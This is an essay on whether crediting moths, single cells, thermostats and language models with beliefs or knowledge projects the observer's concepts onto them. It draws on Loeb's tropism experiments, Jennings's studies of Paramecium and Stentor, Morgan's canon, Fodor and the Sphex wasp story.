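# Whether ascribing knowledge or beliefs to simple organisms and machines projects the observer's concepts onto them

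## The objection and the terms it needs

People say that a moth circling a lamp wants the light, and that a thermostat thinks the room is cold when it switches the heating on. They also say that a language model, a program that writes by predicting what text comes next, knows that Paris is the capital of France. Each of these sentences is an ascription, in which a speaker credits a system with knowing, believing or wanting something. What would have to be true of the moth, the thermostat or the program for the ascription to be true?

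According to an old objection, when someone says that a simple organism or a machine knows or believes something, nothing in the organism or machine makes the sentence true, because the sentence reflects the speaker's concepts and not the thing described. The biologists Jacques Loeb and Herbert Jennings argued over a version of this around 1900, when they disagreed about light-seeking animals and single cells. The reply is that an observer who refuses to use any such words can also get the animal or machine wrong. To judge between the objection and the reply, we need to know what a speaker is committed to by using the words "believes" and "knows".

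### Belief, content and knowledge

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be the case. A belief need not involve reflection or doubt. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) lists the belief that we have heads. A belief's content is what it is about, the part a speaker puts after "believes that". The same content can go with different attitudes, and the difference matters. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that an AI system believing that a war has broken out is very different from its having a war as its goal.

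Many philosophers tie belief to concepts, partly because thoughts recombine. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can normally think that the cat chased the dog, which is easy to explain if both thoughts consist of the same reusable parts. The choice of words also matters in belief reports in a way it does not elsewhere. In W. V. Quine's example, Ralph sees a man in a trench coat and takes him for a spy. Ralph doesn't know that the man is the mayor, whom he would call innocent if asked. The report that Ralph believes the mayor to be a spy is true if it only picks out which man the belief concerns (a de re ascription), but false if it is meant to capture how Ralph thinks of him (de dicto). Read de re, "The moth wants to reach that lamp" is a fairly modest claim. Read de dicto, it credits the moth with some notion of a lamp, which a moth probably lacks. Chalmers would also count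 map-like states as beliefs, such as a mouse's map of places, which can be true or false without having the structure of a sentence.

A belief can also be mistaken, as when someone thinks it is raining and it is not. Wanting rain and getting none is not a mistake. The mistake belongs to the system only if the standard it fails to meet does not depend on the observer's choice, and a mistake of this kind is called misrepresentation. The philosopher Fred Dretske looked for misrepresentation in certain marine bacteria. They contain tiny magnets, which in the northern hemisphere guide them down, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. Dretske held that the magnet has the function of indicating where the safe water lies. If such a bacterium were moved to the southern hemisphere, its magnet would lead it up into the oxygen, whatever any biologist thought. Dretske still did not credit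 the bacteria with beliefs, since they do not learn by association and have no web of such indicators working together. He regarded the question of how rich that web must be as one of terminology.

Some philosophers ask for more than this. Donald Davidson argued that a believer must have the concept of belief, and so must understand that beliefs can be false. *Animal Belief* (2000) finds Davidson's argument inadequate but reaches the same conclusion on different grounds, arguing that a believer must be able to tell true beliefs from false ones, which requires language. This standard seems too strict, because many developmental psychologists think that children do not recognise false beliefs until they are at least three, and it would be strange to conclude that two-year-olds believe nothing.

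Unlike belief, knowledge requires truth, so nobody can know that Lyon is the capital of France, however firmly they believe it. The traditional analysis defines knowledge as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier criticised that analysis in 1963, but most later accounts amend it and keep the belief condition. On any account that keeps this condition, a language model that believes nothing also knows nothing. Knowing how to do something may be an exception, since a spider can perhaps know how to spin a web without holding any beliefs about webs.

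Philosophers agree less on where to look for a belief. Representationalists look inside the system for a stored representation that has the right content and guides inference and action. Dispositionalists look at what the system does and would do. Interpretationists ask whether its behaviour falls into a pattern that an outsider captures best by ascribing beliefs to it. One interpretationist, Daniel Dennett, uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent.

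### The argument

Spelled out, the objection runs as follows, with "knows" or "wants" in place of "believes" where needed:

1. "S believes that P" describes S only if something about S itself makes it true that S believes P, and not something else or nothing.
2. The words that fill the place of P express the speaker's concepts.
3. In simple organisms and machines, nothing about the system itself makes it true that it believes P, and not something else or nothing.
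4. People who make such ascriptions nonetheless treat the belief as a feature of the system.
5. So they are guilty of projection: they treat a feature of their own description as a feature of the thing described.

Premise 2 is true, but it supports much less than it seems to. A geologist who says that a rock weighs four kilograms is using the geologist's own concepts, and the sentence is true even though the rock has no concept of a kilogram. Without premise 3, the fact that a description uses the observer's concepts does not show that it describes only the observer. The analogy is imperfect because a de dicto ascription credits the believer with the concepts it mentions, whereas the geologist does not credit the rock with thinking in kilograms. This difference explains why belief invites the objection and weight does not.

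An interpretationist will reject premise 3 for any system whose behaviour really shows the pattern. The pattern is in the behaviour, even if only someone who thinks in terms of beliefs would notice it.

### Three reasons for premise 3

Critics support premise 3 in three ways, each of which needs different evidence. This grouping and its labels are this report's own, and critics often mix the three.

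One objection, the redundancy objection, is that the mechanism already explains the behaviour, so the mental word adds nothing. Stated that simply, it would apply to people too. A commuter's behaviour also has a mechanism, but a complete physiology of the commuter would not show that the commuter has no belief about when the train leaves. (Eliminativists such as Paul Churchland do expect a mature neuroscience to do away with beliefs, even in people.) The objection needs a specific mechanism, simpler than anything we would call believing, that predicts what the system does in both new and familiar situations. It also needs the ascription to predict nothing further, or to predict wrongly. Behaviour that the ascription predicts and the proposed mechanism does not would count against the objection. The philosophers Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak have suggested where to look for such behaviour.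 Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020) lists flexible use of information about the world as the first of their four criteria for animal belief.

The content objection grants that the system has some inner state but denies that the speaker's words fit it. In Davidson's example, a squirrel runs up a tree and a dog barks up at it. It seems natural to say that the dog believes the squirrel is in the tree, but the dog may not know that trees have roots and need water, so it may lack the concept of a tree. Davidson thought that a belief gets its content from a large network of other beliefs, which the dog lacks, and concluded that the dog has no beliefs at all. His critics answer that dogs have a rich understanding of trees, in which scent and territory are prominent, and that a person can believe that boron is an element while knowing almost nothing else about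 it. Newen and Starzak (2022) argue in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals* that objections of this kind over-intellectualise the way people ascribe beliefs to one another, and then hold animals to that inflated standard.

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, calls the issue moot because the dispute is about whether the concept of belief properly applies, not because we lack facts about animal psychology. That may be right about the word "belief", but experiments can still narrow down the content. If a dog barks just as hard at a rag that smells of squirrel, "squirrel" was too specific a description of what it believes is there. If it ignores the rag, "squirrel" remains a candidate. Each test that separates incompatible contents weakens the content objection. The objection gains force when several such contents fit everything the system does and everything inside it, and no further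 test separates them.

Finally, the triviality objection is that the method used to find a belief here would have found one almost anywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Animal Cognition* (2021) describes a 1944 study in which psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes. The viewers could not help seeing intentions and making up a story. The natural way to check a method more careful than unaided impression is to apply it to a null model, meaning a comparison system known to lack the property in question. If the method gives a positive result there too, its result for the moth is worthless, but if the result is negative, the objection fails against that method. The same check applies to the belief tests that researchers now run on language models. A failed check discredits only the method, since the moth might still have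 beliefs that a better method would find.

### Projection, anthropomorphism and consciousness

Projection and anthropomorphism are different things. Anthropomorphism in the literal sense is the attribution of human-like characteristics to something that is not human, and such attributions can be true, as when we say that chimpanzees have hands. In comparative psychology the word usually also implies that the attribution is mistaken, but a blanket ban on such attributions would assume in advance that the characteristics are uniquely human. Projection is always an error, and it need not involve anything human. A researcher who sorts a machine's internal states into the researcher's own categories, and then claims that the machine uses those categories, may be projecting without likening the machine to a person.

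Whether a system is conscious is also a separate question. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, so a belief need not be an experience, and a creature might feel pain without having any state that a "that"-clause could report. Chalmers proposes "generalized propositional attitudes", a category so broad that even a thermostat has them when it registers one temperature and aims at another, partly to avoid the dispute over whether AI systems have minds. But we learn much less from an ascription in this broad sense than from saying that a person believes something.

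### Morgan's canon

In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan illustrated projection with an imaginary chronometer that can reason and studies other timepieces without opening them. Because it knows only its own works, it assumes that a mainspring and a balance wheel move the hands of every timepiece. It is wrong about the kitchen clock, which runs on weights and a pendulum. Morgan then lets the chronometer open the cases. It draws fairly confident conclusions about other chronometers and simpler timepieces with similar works, but declines to give an opinion on the kitchen clock. Morgan followed the same policy and restricted the book to the higher vertebrates, because the nervous systems of insects differ so much from ours.

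Morgan thus fully accepted premise 2. He held that we interpret animals in terms of the human mind because it is the only one we know at first hand. His rule for doing so carefully, now known as Morgan's canon, is that no one should attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if one "which stands lower in the psychological scale" can account for it. For example, Morgan's fox terrier Tony learned to open the garden gate by putting his head under the latch and lifting it. Tony may only have come to associate the latch with getting out to the street, though an onlooker might say that he understood it.

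Many readers have taken Morgan's canon for a rule of simplicity, a version of Ockham's razor. In *Morgan's Canon*, Thomas (2019) traces the mistake to 1896 and finds it in 18 of 32 history of psychology textbooks published between 1991 and 2005. Yet on the page after the canon, Morgan wrote that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". He observed that creation by divine command is a simpler explanation than evolution. He also conceded that reasoning can be the simpler explanation of an animal's behavior, and thought this was why people accept it too readily.

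The real basis of the canon is evolutionary. If evolution shapes each species' faculties to its own circumstances, a dog may surpass us in one faculty, fall short in another and lack a third, so we cannot presume that it has every human faculty in a reduced form. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, identify two assumptions behind this reasoning: an organism with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If both hold, behaviour that the lower faculty could produce by itself is no reason to think that the higher one evolved. Neither assumption obviously applies to machines, so applying the canon to a thermostat or a language model requires a different justification.

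The simplicity reading is still dominant, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, but it is hard to apply because there are several kinds of simplicity. Chimpanzees competing for food, for example, take account of what a rival can see. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call think it simpler to suppose that the chimpanzees understand seeing than that they have learned a separate rule for every situation. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk think it simpler to suppose that the chimpanzees read only behaviour, since a mind-reader would have to read behaviour anyway. Appealing to simplicity therefore does not settle the disagreement.

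Morgan's canon does little to support the redundancy objection either. It ranks psychological processes as lower or higher than one another, and does not oppose mechanism to psychology. In the 1903 edition, Morgan added that the canon does not rule out higher processes where there is independent evidence that the animal has them. Curry, in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief* (2023), complains that researchers have often misread it as condemning all mentalistic interpretations.

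### Mechanomorphism

An observer can also err in the other direction. Karlsson (2012) defines mechanomorphism as the habit of attributing mechanical properties to things that are not mechanical. The relevant error here is slightly narrower. An observer describes a living thing as a simple machine because they expect to find a machine. This is projection too, as in the case of the moth, but the concepts come from engineering rather than psychology.

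Karlsson's main example is *The New Anthropomorphism* (1992), in which John S. Kennedy compares animals to heat-seeking missiles. Engineers build the missile for a purpose and it moves accordingly, but the missile itself has no purpose. Kennedy argues that natural selection similarly explains why an animal behaves as if it had aims, and that saying it eats because it is hungry, with eating as its conscious purpose, is as presumptuous as crediting the missile with a purpose. Karlsson accepts the comparison as an illustration of two different questions, why a behaviour evolved and how it comes about in the individual, but objects that Kennedy moves from "animals are in one respect like machines" to "animals are machines", and so from analogy to what Karlsson calls homology. Karlsson's objection seems right, because our knowledge of how the missile is built gives us independent grounds for denying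 that it has purposes, while whether the animal is like the missile in that respect was the question at issue.

Eileen Crist, whom Karlsson contrasts with Kennedy, argues in *Images of Animals* (1999) that technical language is no more neutral than everyday language, and that the theory obscures the individual animal. Karlsson would not ban either mechanical or human terms, because both can reveal something true as long as nobody mistakes a useful similarity for identity.

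The tests Karlsson reviews for telling good uses from bad are not equally good. Françoise Wemelsfelder and colleagues had people describe animals with words such as "irritable" and "playful", and used statistics to check whether the observers agreed. Agreement is reassuring, but it cannot exclude projection, because people watching moving triangles may also agree with one another. Kristin Andrews's proposal is more demanding: an ascription belongs in the study of behaviour if it repeatedly accompanies successful predictions. Mechanical descriptions can be put to the same test, and they can fail it too.

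## Light-seeking animals and single cells

Jacques Loeb offered a specific mechanism for animals' movement towards light, which is the kind of explanation the redundancy objection needs. *Forced Movements, Tropisms, and Animal Conduct* (Loeb 1918) gave a full statement of it some thirty years after he first proposed it. He called such movements tropisms, the botanists' word for the bending of plants towards light, because he believed that plants and animals were doing essentially the same thing.

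### How light steers an animal

A caterpillar's left and right halves match. Its two eyes contain the same light-sensitive substances and connect through matching parts of the brain to matching muscles. When light from a window reaches both eyes equally, the same amount of chemical change takes place in each, the muscles on the two sides are equally tense, and the caterpillar crawls straight ahead.

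If the window is to the caterpillar's right, more chemical change takes place in the right eye, which raises the tension in the muscles that turn the head to the right. The brain still sends equal impulses for crawling to both sides, but the tenser muscles respond more strongly, so the caterpillar turns. Once it faces the window, both eyes are equally lit, so it stops turning and crawls straight towards the light. In animals that flee light, the effect on the muscles is reversed.

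An animal facing directly away from the light also has equally lit eyes, so the mechanism alone doesn't explain why a light-seeking animal doesn't crawl away. To explain this, Loeb relied on other biologists' observations that light from behind hinders forward movement in such animals.

Loeb tested this account against the explanation an onlooker might give, that the animals want to be somewhere bright. He put light-seeking caterpillars in a glass tube pointing at a window, with the far half in direct sunlight and the half nearest the window in shade. The caterpillars crawled out of the sunlight into the shade and stayed at the window end. If they had wanted to be somewhere bright, they would have stayed in the sunlight.

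The physiologist Walter Garrey painted over one eye of a robber fly, a light-seeking insect. The legs on the side of the open eye bent, the legs on the other side stretched out, and the fly walked in circles towards the open eye. Garrey cracked the paint off after two or three days. Both eyes now received the same light, but the one that had been covered was more sensitive, and the fly circled towards that side instead, sometimes for an hour or two. Loeb's mechanism predicts this reversal. Habit doesn't explain it, because it would have kept the fly turning the old way, and the fly can't have been turning away from a covered eye, because neither eye was covered any more.

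### Animals as photometers

Bradley Patten tested blowfly larvae, which crawl away from light, by placing them between two lamps. When the lamps were equally bright, a larva crawled at right angles to the beams. When one lamp was brighter, the larva veered towards the dimmer one, and Patten measured the angle on thousands of trails.

Loeb's explanation is that the larva turns until its two light-sensitive areas again receive equal light. If those areas are treated as two flat surfaces set at an angle to each other, Patten's geometry amounts to a simple formula:

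tan δ = k × (I₁ − I₂) / (I₁ + I₂)

Here δ is the angle by which the larva veers, I₁ and I₂ are the brightnesses of the two lamps, and k is a constant that depends only on the angle between the surfaces. With k set at 1.1, the formula fits the measurements closely:

| How much dimmer the weaker lamp was | Angle from the formula | Average angle measured |
|---|---|---|
| 8⅓% | 2.7° | 2.8° |
| 16⅔% | 5.7° | 5.8° |
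| 25% | 8.9° | 8.9° |
| 33⅓% | 12.4° | 11.9° |
| 50% | 20.1° | 20.3° |

The formula also implies that only the ratio of the lamps' brightness matters, and Patten found much the same angles whether he used one lamp filament or five. The formula fits poorly when one side is completely dark, giving about 48° when the larvae turned by 78° on average. A larva's head does not consist of two flat plates, so the mismatch is a fault of the simplified geometry more than of Loeb's idea.

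In 1917 Loeb and John Northrop in effect used barnacle larvae as a photometer, to compare the brightness of lamps. They released a stream of larvae from a pipette into a dish where two beams crossed at right angles, and measured the direction of the white trail the swarm made on the dark bottom. With equal lamps the trail ran at 45.6°, almost exactly halfway between the beams. As the difference in brightness grew, the trail shifted towards the brighter lamp, to 40° when that lamp was twice as bright and 34.4° when it was four times as bright.

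Loeb and Northrop then made one lamp flicker by placing in front of it a spinning disc with a quarter cut out. Robert Bunsen and Henry Roscoe had established that the effect of light in photochemical reactions depends on its intensity multiplied by its duration. By this law, a lamp visible for a quarter of the time should act like a steady lamp a quarter as bright. The trails matched this prediction to within about two degrees, running at 44.9°, 38.3° and 34.1°, compared with 45.6°, 40° and 34.4° for steady lamps.

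These results count heavily against saying that the larvae want to reach a lamp. Loeb borrowed the biologist Georges Bohn's comparison with a person lost in the dark who sees two lit houses. The person walks to one of the houses, whereas the larvae head for a point between the two lights that depends on how bright each one is. Even the modest de re reading of "it wants to reach that lamp", described in the previous section, wrongly predicts that the larvae will head for one lamp, while the mechanism predicts their direction to within a degree or two.

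Loeb wrote that such movements look to a layman like expressions of will, "whereas in reality the animal is forced to go where carried by its legs." He also rejected curiosity and pleasure as explanations, since plants bend towards windows without being credited with curiosity, and people whose balance is disturbed by disease can make forced movements without feeling pleasure in them. He added that science at present has no place for the sensations of lower animals because we cannot measure them. (He also cited a light-following electric "dog", discussed in a later section.) But an animal may have sensations that we cannot measure. Loeb declared his theory proved for all classes of the animal kingdom, including single cells, but results from caterpillars, flies and barnacle larvae do not show that every animal moves in this way.

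The barnacle experiment is also limited because each measurement averaged the paths of thousands of larvae. A swarm can move in an orderly way even if its members do not steer as the theory says. Herbert Jennings showed that this happens in single-celled organisms.

### How *Paramecium* gathers without aiming

*Paramecium* is a single-celled pond organism that swims by beating the fine hairs, or cilia, on its surface. The researcher Mendelssohn put many of these cells in a trough ten centimetres long, heated one end to 38°C and kept the other at 26°C. Within 5 to 15 minutes the cells had moved to the cooler end in a fairly compact mass. Mendelssohn gave an explanation of the same form as Loeb's, that the cilia on the warmer side beat harder and so turned the cell away from the heat.

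Jennings (1904), in *Contributions to the Study of the Behavior of Lower Organisms*, repeated the experiment with a simpler apparatus that let him follow individual cells under a microscope. He described the behaviour most fully in *Oxytricha*, a relative of *Paramecium* that is easier to watch because it does not constantly spin. A heated *Oxytricha* backed up, turned to its right regardless of where the heat came from, and swam forward again. It repeated this if the new direction led into more hot water, and kept going once it happened to head for cooler water. The group moved steadily away from the heat, although no individual steered away from it.

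In *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906), Jennings called the corresponding response in *Paramecium* the avoiding reaction. A *Paramecium* that meets hot water, a strong chemical or a solid obstacle swims backwards, then swings its front end in a circle while its cilia draw in samples of water from one direction after another. When a sample no longer contains the irritant, the cell swims off in that direction.

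Several of Jennings's observations are hard to reconcile with Loeb's mechanism. A *Paramecium* always turns towards the side opposite its mouth, and it did so even when Jennings touched that side with a fine glass point. If the stimulated side drove the response, the direction of the turn should have depended on which side he touched. He also dropped cells straight into a salt solution, which surrounded them evenly and so created no difference between their two sides. They still gave the avoiding reaction, but stopped after a while. A change over time usually triggers the reaction, and only if the change is in the wrong direction. Cells coming from plain water avoided a drop of weak salt solution, but cells coming from a stronger solution collected in the same weak one in large numbers.

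The second group gathers in the weaker salt without seeking it out, although to an onlooker it would seem to be doing so. Jennings showed this with a control that used a drop of weak acid, in which *Paramecium* also collects. He marked a ring on the cover glass and found that as many cells passed under it before he put acid there as afterwards, so the acid attracted none of them. Cells swam in by chance, did not react on entering, and gave the avoiding reaction each time they reached the edge on their way out.

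Loeb objected that explaining behaviour by the "selection of random movements" was anthropomorphic and could not be put in the language of physics. His more substantial reply came from the biologist Frank Bancroft. If we covered one eye of a shrimp-like amphipod and removed the legs on the same side, it would swim in a spiral and always turn the same way, as many single cells do, but light would still steer it through the tension of its muscles. A fixed direction of turning is therefore compatible with Loeb's account, and Bancroft may well have been right about light and the single-celled *Euglena*. But this reply does not explain why *Paramecium* reacts when a chemical surrounds it evenly.

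Jennings conceded that many symmetrical animals do turn directly towards or away from a stimulus, and that an electric current makes *Paramecium* behave partly as Loeb's theory requires. His evidence therefore shows that Loeb's mechanism is not general, but not that *Paramecium* wants anything. The avoiding reaction is itself a simple mechanism, and it explains the gathering without reference to a goal. Jennings said much the same of bacteria that turn back from water without oxygen. They need the oxygen, but he saw no reason to credit them with "a knowledge or idea of that relation", because the lack of oxygen disturbs their chemistry, which changes how they swim.

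### The changing responses of *Stentor*

*Stentor roeselii* is a trumpet-shaped single cell that attaches itself to pond debris, lives in a tube of mucus and feeds on particles that its cilia sweep towards its mouth. When Jennings directed a fine jet of water at one, it contracted into its tube at once. It came out again after about half a minute and did not contract at the next jet. Tiredness doesn't explain this, since cells he stimulated more strongly kept contracting for an hour or more.

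He then released a cloud of red carmine particles into the current that carries food to the mouth. The cell kept feeding at first, then bent to one side, sometimes repeatedly. When the particles kept coming, it briefly reversed its cilia, which pushed them away. When more still arrived, it contracted into its tube for about half a minute. If it met carmine again on coming out, it contracted immediately, without bending first. It repeated this for ten or fifteen minutes, staying in a little longer each time. Finally it broke its attachment, swam away and built a new tube elsewhere.

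The carmine was the same throughout, so the cell itself must have changed. Jennings said that its "physiological state" had changed, and inferred at least five such states from the five responses. Loeb called such explanations vague, with some justification. If our only evidence for a state is the response it is supposed to explain, naming the state adds little. But the observation is still a problem for Loeb, because he explained responses by how the stimulus falls on the body, and here the response changed under the same stimulus.

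For decades many biologists thought that the *Stentor* sequence could not be reproduced, mainly because of a 1967 experiment by Reynierse and Walsh. Reynierse and Walsh could not obtain *S. roeselii* and used *S. coeruleus* instead, a species that prefers to swim and soon detached itself whenever they added carmine. In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) see this as an example of the tendency to be less critical of experiments that give the expected result. This is close to mechanomorphism, since these biologists expected a single cell to be simple and so accepted a test on the wrong species.

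A group at Harvard eventually found the right species, *Stentor roeselii*, in an English golf course pond, according to Scientific American. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, filmed its responses. Carmine rarely had any effect in their experiments, so they used pulses of plastic beads suspended in sodium azide solution. All 44 cells that detached had contracted first, and 30 of them had also bent their bodies or changed the beat of their cilia. Among cells that both contracted and gave one of these milder responses, the milder response came first in 40 of 44 cases. Few cells went through the whole sequence, and individuals differed a great deal, with one contracting twenty times after a single pulse.

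This is good evidence that the order is real, but weaker evidence that the cells were responding differently to an unchanged stimulus, because sodium azide is a poison and, as Dexter and colleagues note, may have built up from one pulse to the next. They also did not set aside time to observe undisturbed cells, although only 10 of 70 cells showed any of the behaviours before the first pulse.

One finding by Dexter and colleagues counts against Jennings's interpretation. Jennings compared the sequence to learning because the cell moves on to a new response when the previous one has failed. But after each contraction, the chance that a cell would detach was about one half, however many times it had already contracted. They compare this to tossing a fair coin, and still call the sequence decision-making, in the sense that the organism "changes its mind". The comparison with a change of mind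 seems strained, at least for this last step. Someone who gives up on a remedy because it keeps failing becomes more likely to give up with each failure, but these cells did not become more likely to detach with each contraction. The earlier steps may be different, since mild responses do tend to come before drastic ones.

Better evidence of learning in single cells may come from the psychologist Beatrice Gelber's 1950s experiments on *Paramecium*. Gelber repeatedly dipped a wire coated with bacteria, which *Paramecium* eats, into a culture. Afterwards, more cells clung to the wire even when it was clean. This did not happen in cultures where Gelber had dipped only a clean wire. Donald Jensen suggested that the bacteria had changed the cells' tendency to cling to things, perhaps by giving off carbon dioxide. This is a serious alternative, because carbon dioxide makes water slightly acidic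 and *Paramecium* collects in weak acid. The clean-wire cultures do not rule it out, because they received no bacteria from the wire. Gershman and colleagues think later biologists dismissed Gelber's work too readily, but they describe the wider record of learning experiments on single cells as equivocal.

### An *Amoeba* as large as a whale

Jennings would not say that single cells have minds, but he thought observers had been too quick to rule it out. He once watched a large *Amoeba*, a single cell that hunts by flowing around its prey, swallow a smaller one, which then worked its way out. The large one reversed course and swallowed it again. When the small one escaped a second time, the large one did not follow. Jennings found it hard to believe that a present stimulus alone had caused the reversal, and thought that having held the prey must have changed the pursuer.

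He was convinced that if *Amoeba* were big enough to be part of everyday life, people would credit it with hunger and desire "on precisely the same basis as we attribute these things to the dog." If it were as large as a whale, he wrote, crediting it with simple states of consciousness might save someone's life by helping them foresee what it would do. We treat dogs this way because it works, and we don't do the same with stones because it would mislead us.

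This anticipates the intentional stance, although Jennings was writing about consciousness as well as desire. It also partly answers the triviality objection, because stones fail the test and so not everything counts as having a mind. His definitions of individual mental words are much looser. He says that *Amoeba* "perceives" anything it reacts to, and by that standard litmus paper would count as perceiving acid.

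The usefulness of ascribing a mental state to an organism is also only limited evidence that the organism has it. A swimmer who flees a whale-sized *Amoeba* because it looks hungry may be doing the right thing whether or not the *Amoeba* feels hunger, and a swimmer who understood its mechanism might do even better. Jennings accepted this, writing that such impressions do not demonstrate consciousness and that no amount of objective knowledge could settle whether consciousness exists outside oneself.

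The psychologist Margaret Floy Washburn raised the same difficulty in the 1917 edition of *The Animal Mind*, parts of which have been republished as *Excerpts from Washburn's The Evidence of Mind* (2023). She claimed that there is no objective proof of mind "whose absence may be regarded as proof of the absence of mind." We may be able to conclude that an animal has a mind because it passes a test, but never that it lacks one because it fails. Washburn is sometimes misread as making the broader claim that there can be no objective proof of mind.

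Washburn considered several proposed criteria for consciousness in animals. She argued that choosing between stimuli is not enough, because when someone adds hydrochloric acid to silver nitrate, the chlorine "chooses" the silver. Acting for a useful end is not enough either, since it consists of such choices. Loeb had once proposed learning from experience as the criterion, but the wood of a violin also changes gradually with playing. Only very rapid learning convinced Washburn, as when a person opens a combination lock by luck and then opens it without hesitation the next time. Cats fail that test, but she thought it improbable that they lack consciousness altogether, because their nervous systems are so much like ours. She concluded, "We know not where consciousness begins in the animal world."

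She was more sceptical about the *Amoeba* hunt than Jennings was. Contact with the prey might have left part of the pursuer more excitable for a moment, so that a slight disturbance in the water was enough to set it moving again. We could then explain why it turned back without assuming that it remembered anything. This version of the redundancy objection is better than most because we can test it. If a pursuer turned back even after a long delay in still water, that would count against it.

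Washburn's argument is about consciousness and does not apply directly to wanting or believing. If wanting something partly means being disposed to pursue it in varied ways, then an animal's behavior in new situations is evidence of whether it wants something, and repeated failure to adapt is evidence that it doesn't.

### Fodor's line between people and paramecia

Jerry Fodor's *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986) tries to identify what single cells lack. Fodor, a philosopher who explained human thought in terms of mental representations, was responding to the worry that anyone who attributes them to people must also attribute them to paramecia, and then to thermostats.

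Fodor argued that paramecia respond only to properties that figure in laws of nature, such as the intensity of light, whereas people can also respond to properties that figure in no such law, such as being a crumpled shirt. No sense organ could detect crumpled shirts as such, because no law connects them with a particular effect on the senses. To recognise one, a person has to infer that it is there from properties the senses can detect, and Fodor held that inference requires representations.

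Jennings's observations of *Paramecium* mostly fit this account. The cells often settle against solid objects, which usually have bacteria on them, but they settle just as readily on torn filter paper that has none. They seem to respond to soft, fibrous contact rather than to food. The same salt solution repels cells in one experiment and retains them in another, but the rise or fall in concentration they respond to is still a physical quantity, so this too is compatible with Fodor's view.

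*Stentor* is a harder case for Fodor. According to Jennings, carmine, various chemicals and changes in osmotic pressure all produce similar sequences of responses. All of them interfere with the cell's normal activities, but such interference, like being a crumpled shirt, is not a property in physics. Fodor could reply that each disturbs the cell through a different physical property, and that the disturbances happen to lead to the same responses. Exposing *Stentor* to chemically inert particles that block feeding could distinguish the two accounts. Fodor would have more trouble explaining the result if the cell went through its sequence than if it ignored the particles.

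The limited evidence slightly favours Fodor. Jennings noted that carmine usually irritates the cell chemically as well, and that the cell reacts sooner when this happens. Dexter and colleagues got reliable responses only with beads in a poisonous solution. Until someone separates the two factors, "it is being poisoned" and "it cannot feed" are equally good descriptions of what the cell registers, which is when the content objection is strongest.

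Even if Fodor is right, Loeb may still have been wrong about single cells. A *Stentor* may have no representations in Fodor's sense and still have internal states that change what it does next. Fodor's distinction does not separate such a cell from a caterpillar that light steers directly.

### The digger wasp that would not stop checking

The best-known case of mechanomorphism concerns the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to the mouth of her burrow and leaves it there while she inspects the inside. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket in. In the nineteenth century the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away while a wasp was inside. She came out, dragged it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again. Fabre did this about forty times, and she inspected the burrow again each time.

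Dean Wooldridge retold the story in 1963 to show that apparently thoughtful behaviour can be mechanical. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for this kind of mindless repetition, and Daniel Dennett used the wasp in writing about free will. In *The Sphex Story* (2013), Fred Keijzer traced the anecdote to its origins and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. Fabre had tried the same trick on wasps from another colony, which took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions, but the retellings left these wasps out. Later observers also got varying results.

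Those other wasps show that "it repeats the routine for as long as the cricket keeps moving" is false as a description of the species, just as "it wants to reach the lamp" is false of Loeb's larvae, but they do not show that *Sphex* understands what it is doing. Repetition by itself is not a sign of mindlessness either. If the cricket has moved while the wasp was underground, another animal may be nearby, and checking the burrow again would be a sensible precaution. To find out whether the wasp is taking that precaution, an experimenter would have to vary what is in the burrow as well as where the cricket lies.

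## Conditioned dogs, pigeons and pea plants

One way to avoid projection is to stop using mental words altogether. Beer, Bethe and Uexküll, three physiologists at the zoological station in Naples, proposed this in April 1899 in *Vorschläge zu einer objektivierenden Nomenklatur in der Physiologie des Nervensystems* (roughly, "proposals for an objective vocabulary in the physiology of the nervous system"). They pointed out that people know sensations only from their own case, see only movements everywhere else, and attribute sensations to other people and the higher animals by analogy. They wrote that even this unscientific aid is missing for lower animals, yet physiologists went on describing them in words that implied sensation.

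Their vocabulary distinguished the stimulus from the process in the nerves and from any sensation. "Light" can mean either a wave or an experience, so they recommended "light waves" for the stimulus. They called an eye a photoreceptor. They reserved "reflex" for a response that always takes the same course, and coined "antiklise" for one that earlier stimuli can change. They replaced "memory" with "remanence of the stimulus", meaning the after-effect of a stimulus on later reactions. They classed everything that others had called conscious action as antiklise, and held that the question of whether it really was conscious did not exist for comparative physiology.

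"Receptor" is still the standard word, deservedly, because an experimenter can establish that an organ is a receptor without guessing what the animal feels. "Remanence" is less successful. It covers any after-effect of a stimulus, so it doesn't distinguish a dog that limps because it trod on a thorn yesterday from a dog that now walks around the thorn bush. The new words also expressed the observer's concepts, as any words would. In a footnote, Beer and colleagues held that comparing animals with machines has scientific value and that attributing human qualities to animals has none, which guards against one kind of projection but invites mechanomorphism. In another, they conceded that a stimulus is itself only a sensation that the observer has objectified.

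### Pavlov's dogs

Most physiologists ignored the proposal, and the three had distanced themselves from it by the time psychologists took it up. One physiologist who did notice it was Ivan Pavlov, who lists it in *Conditioned Reflexes* (1927), with the work of Loeb and Jennings, among the steps towards an objective study of behaviour.

While studying digestion, Pavlov had to deal with what physiologists called psychic secretion, as when a dog's mouth waters before any food reaches it. In 1901, after a bitter conflict with his student A. T. Snarskii, he turned against the intuitive explanation that the dog is thinking of food, and against other explanations of this kind. He later argued that psychology was not an exact science, and that physiologists who relied on it would be relying on something less secure than physiology. As evidence he cited Wilhelm Wundt, the founder of experimental psychology,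 who had said in 1913 that nobody could write a common psychology examination because every professor had a different idea of the subject. A reflex, by contrast, necessarily connects a stimulus to a response along a definite nerve path.

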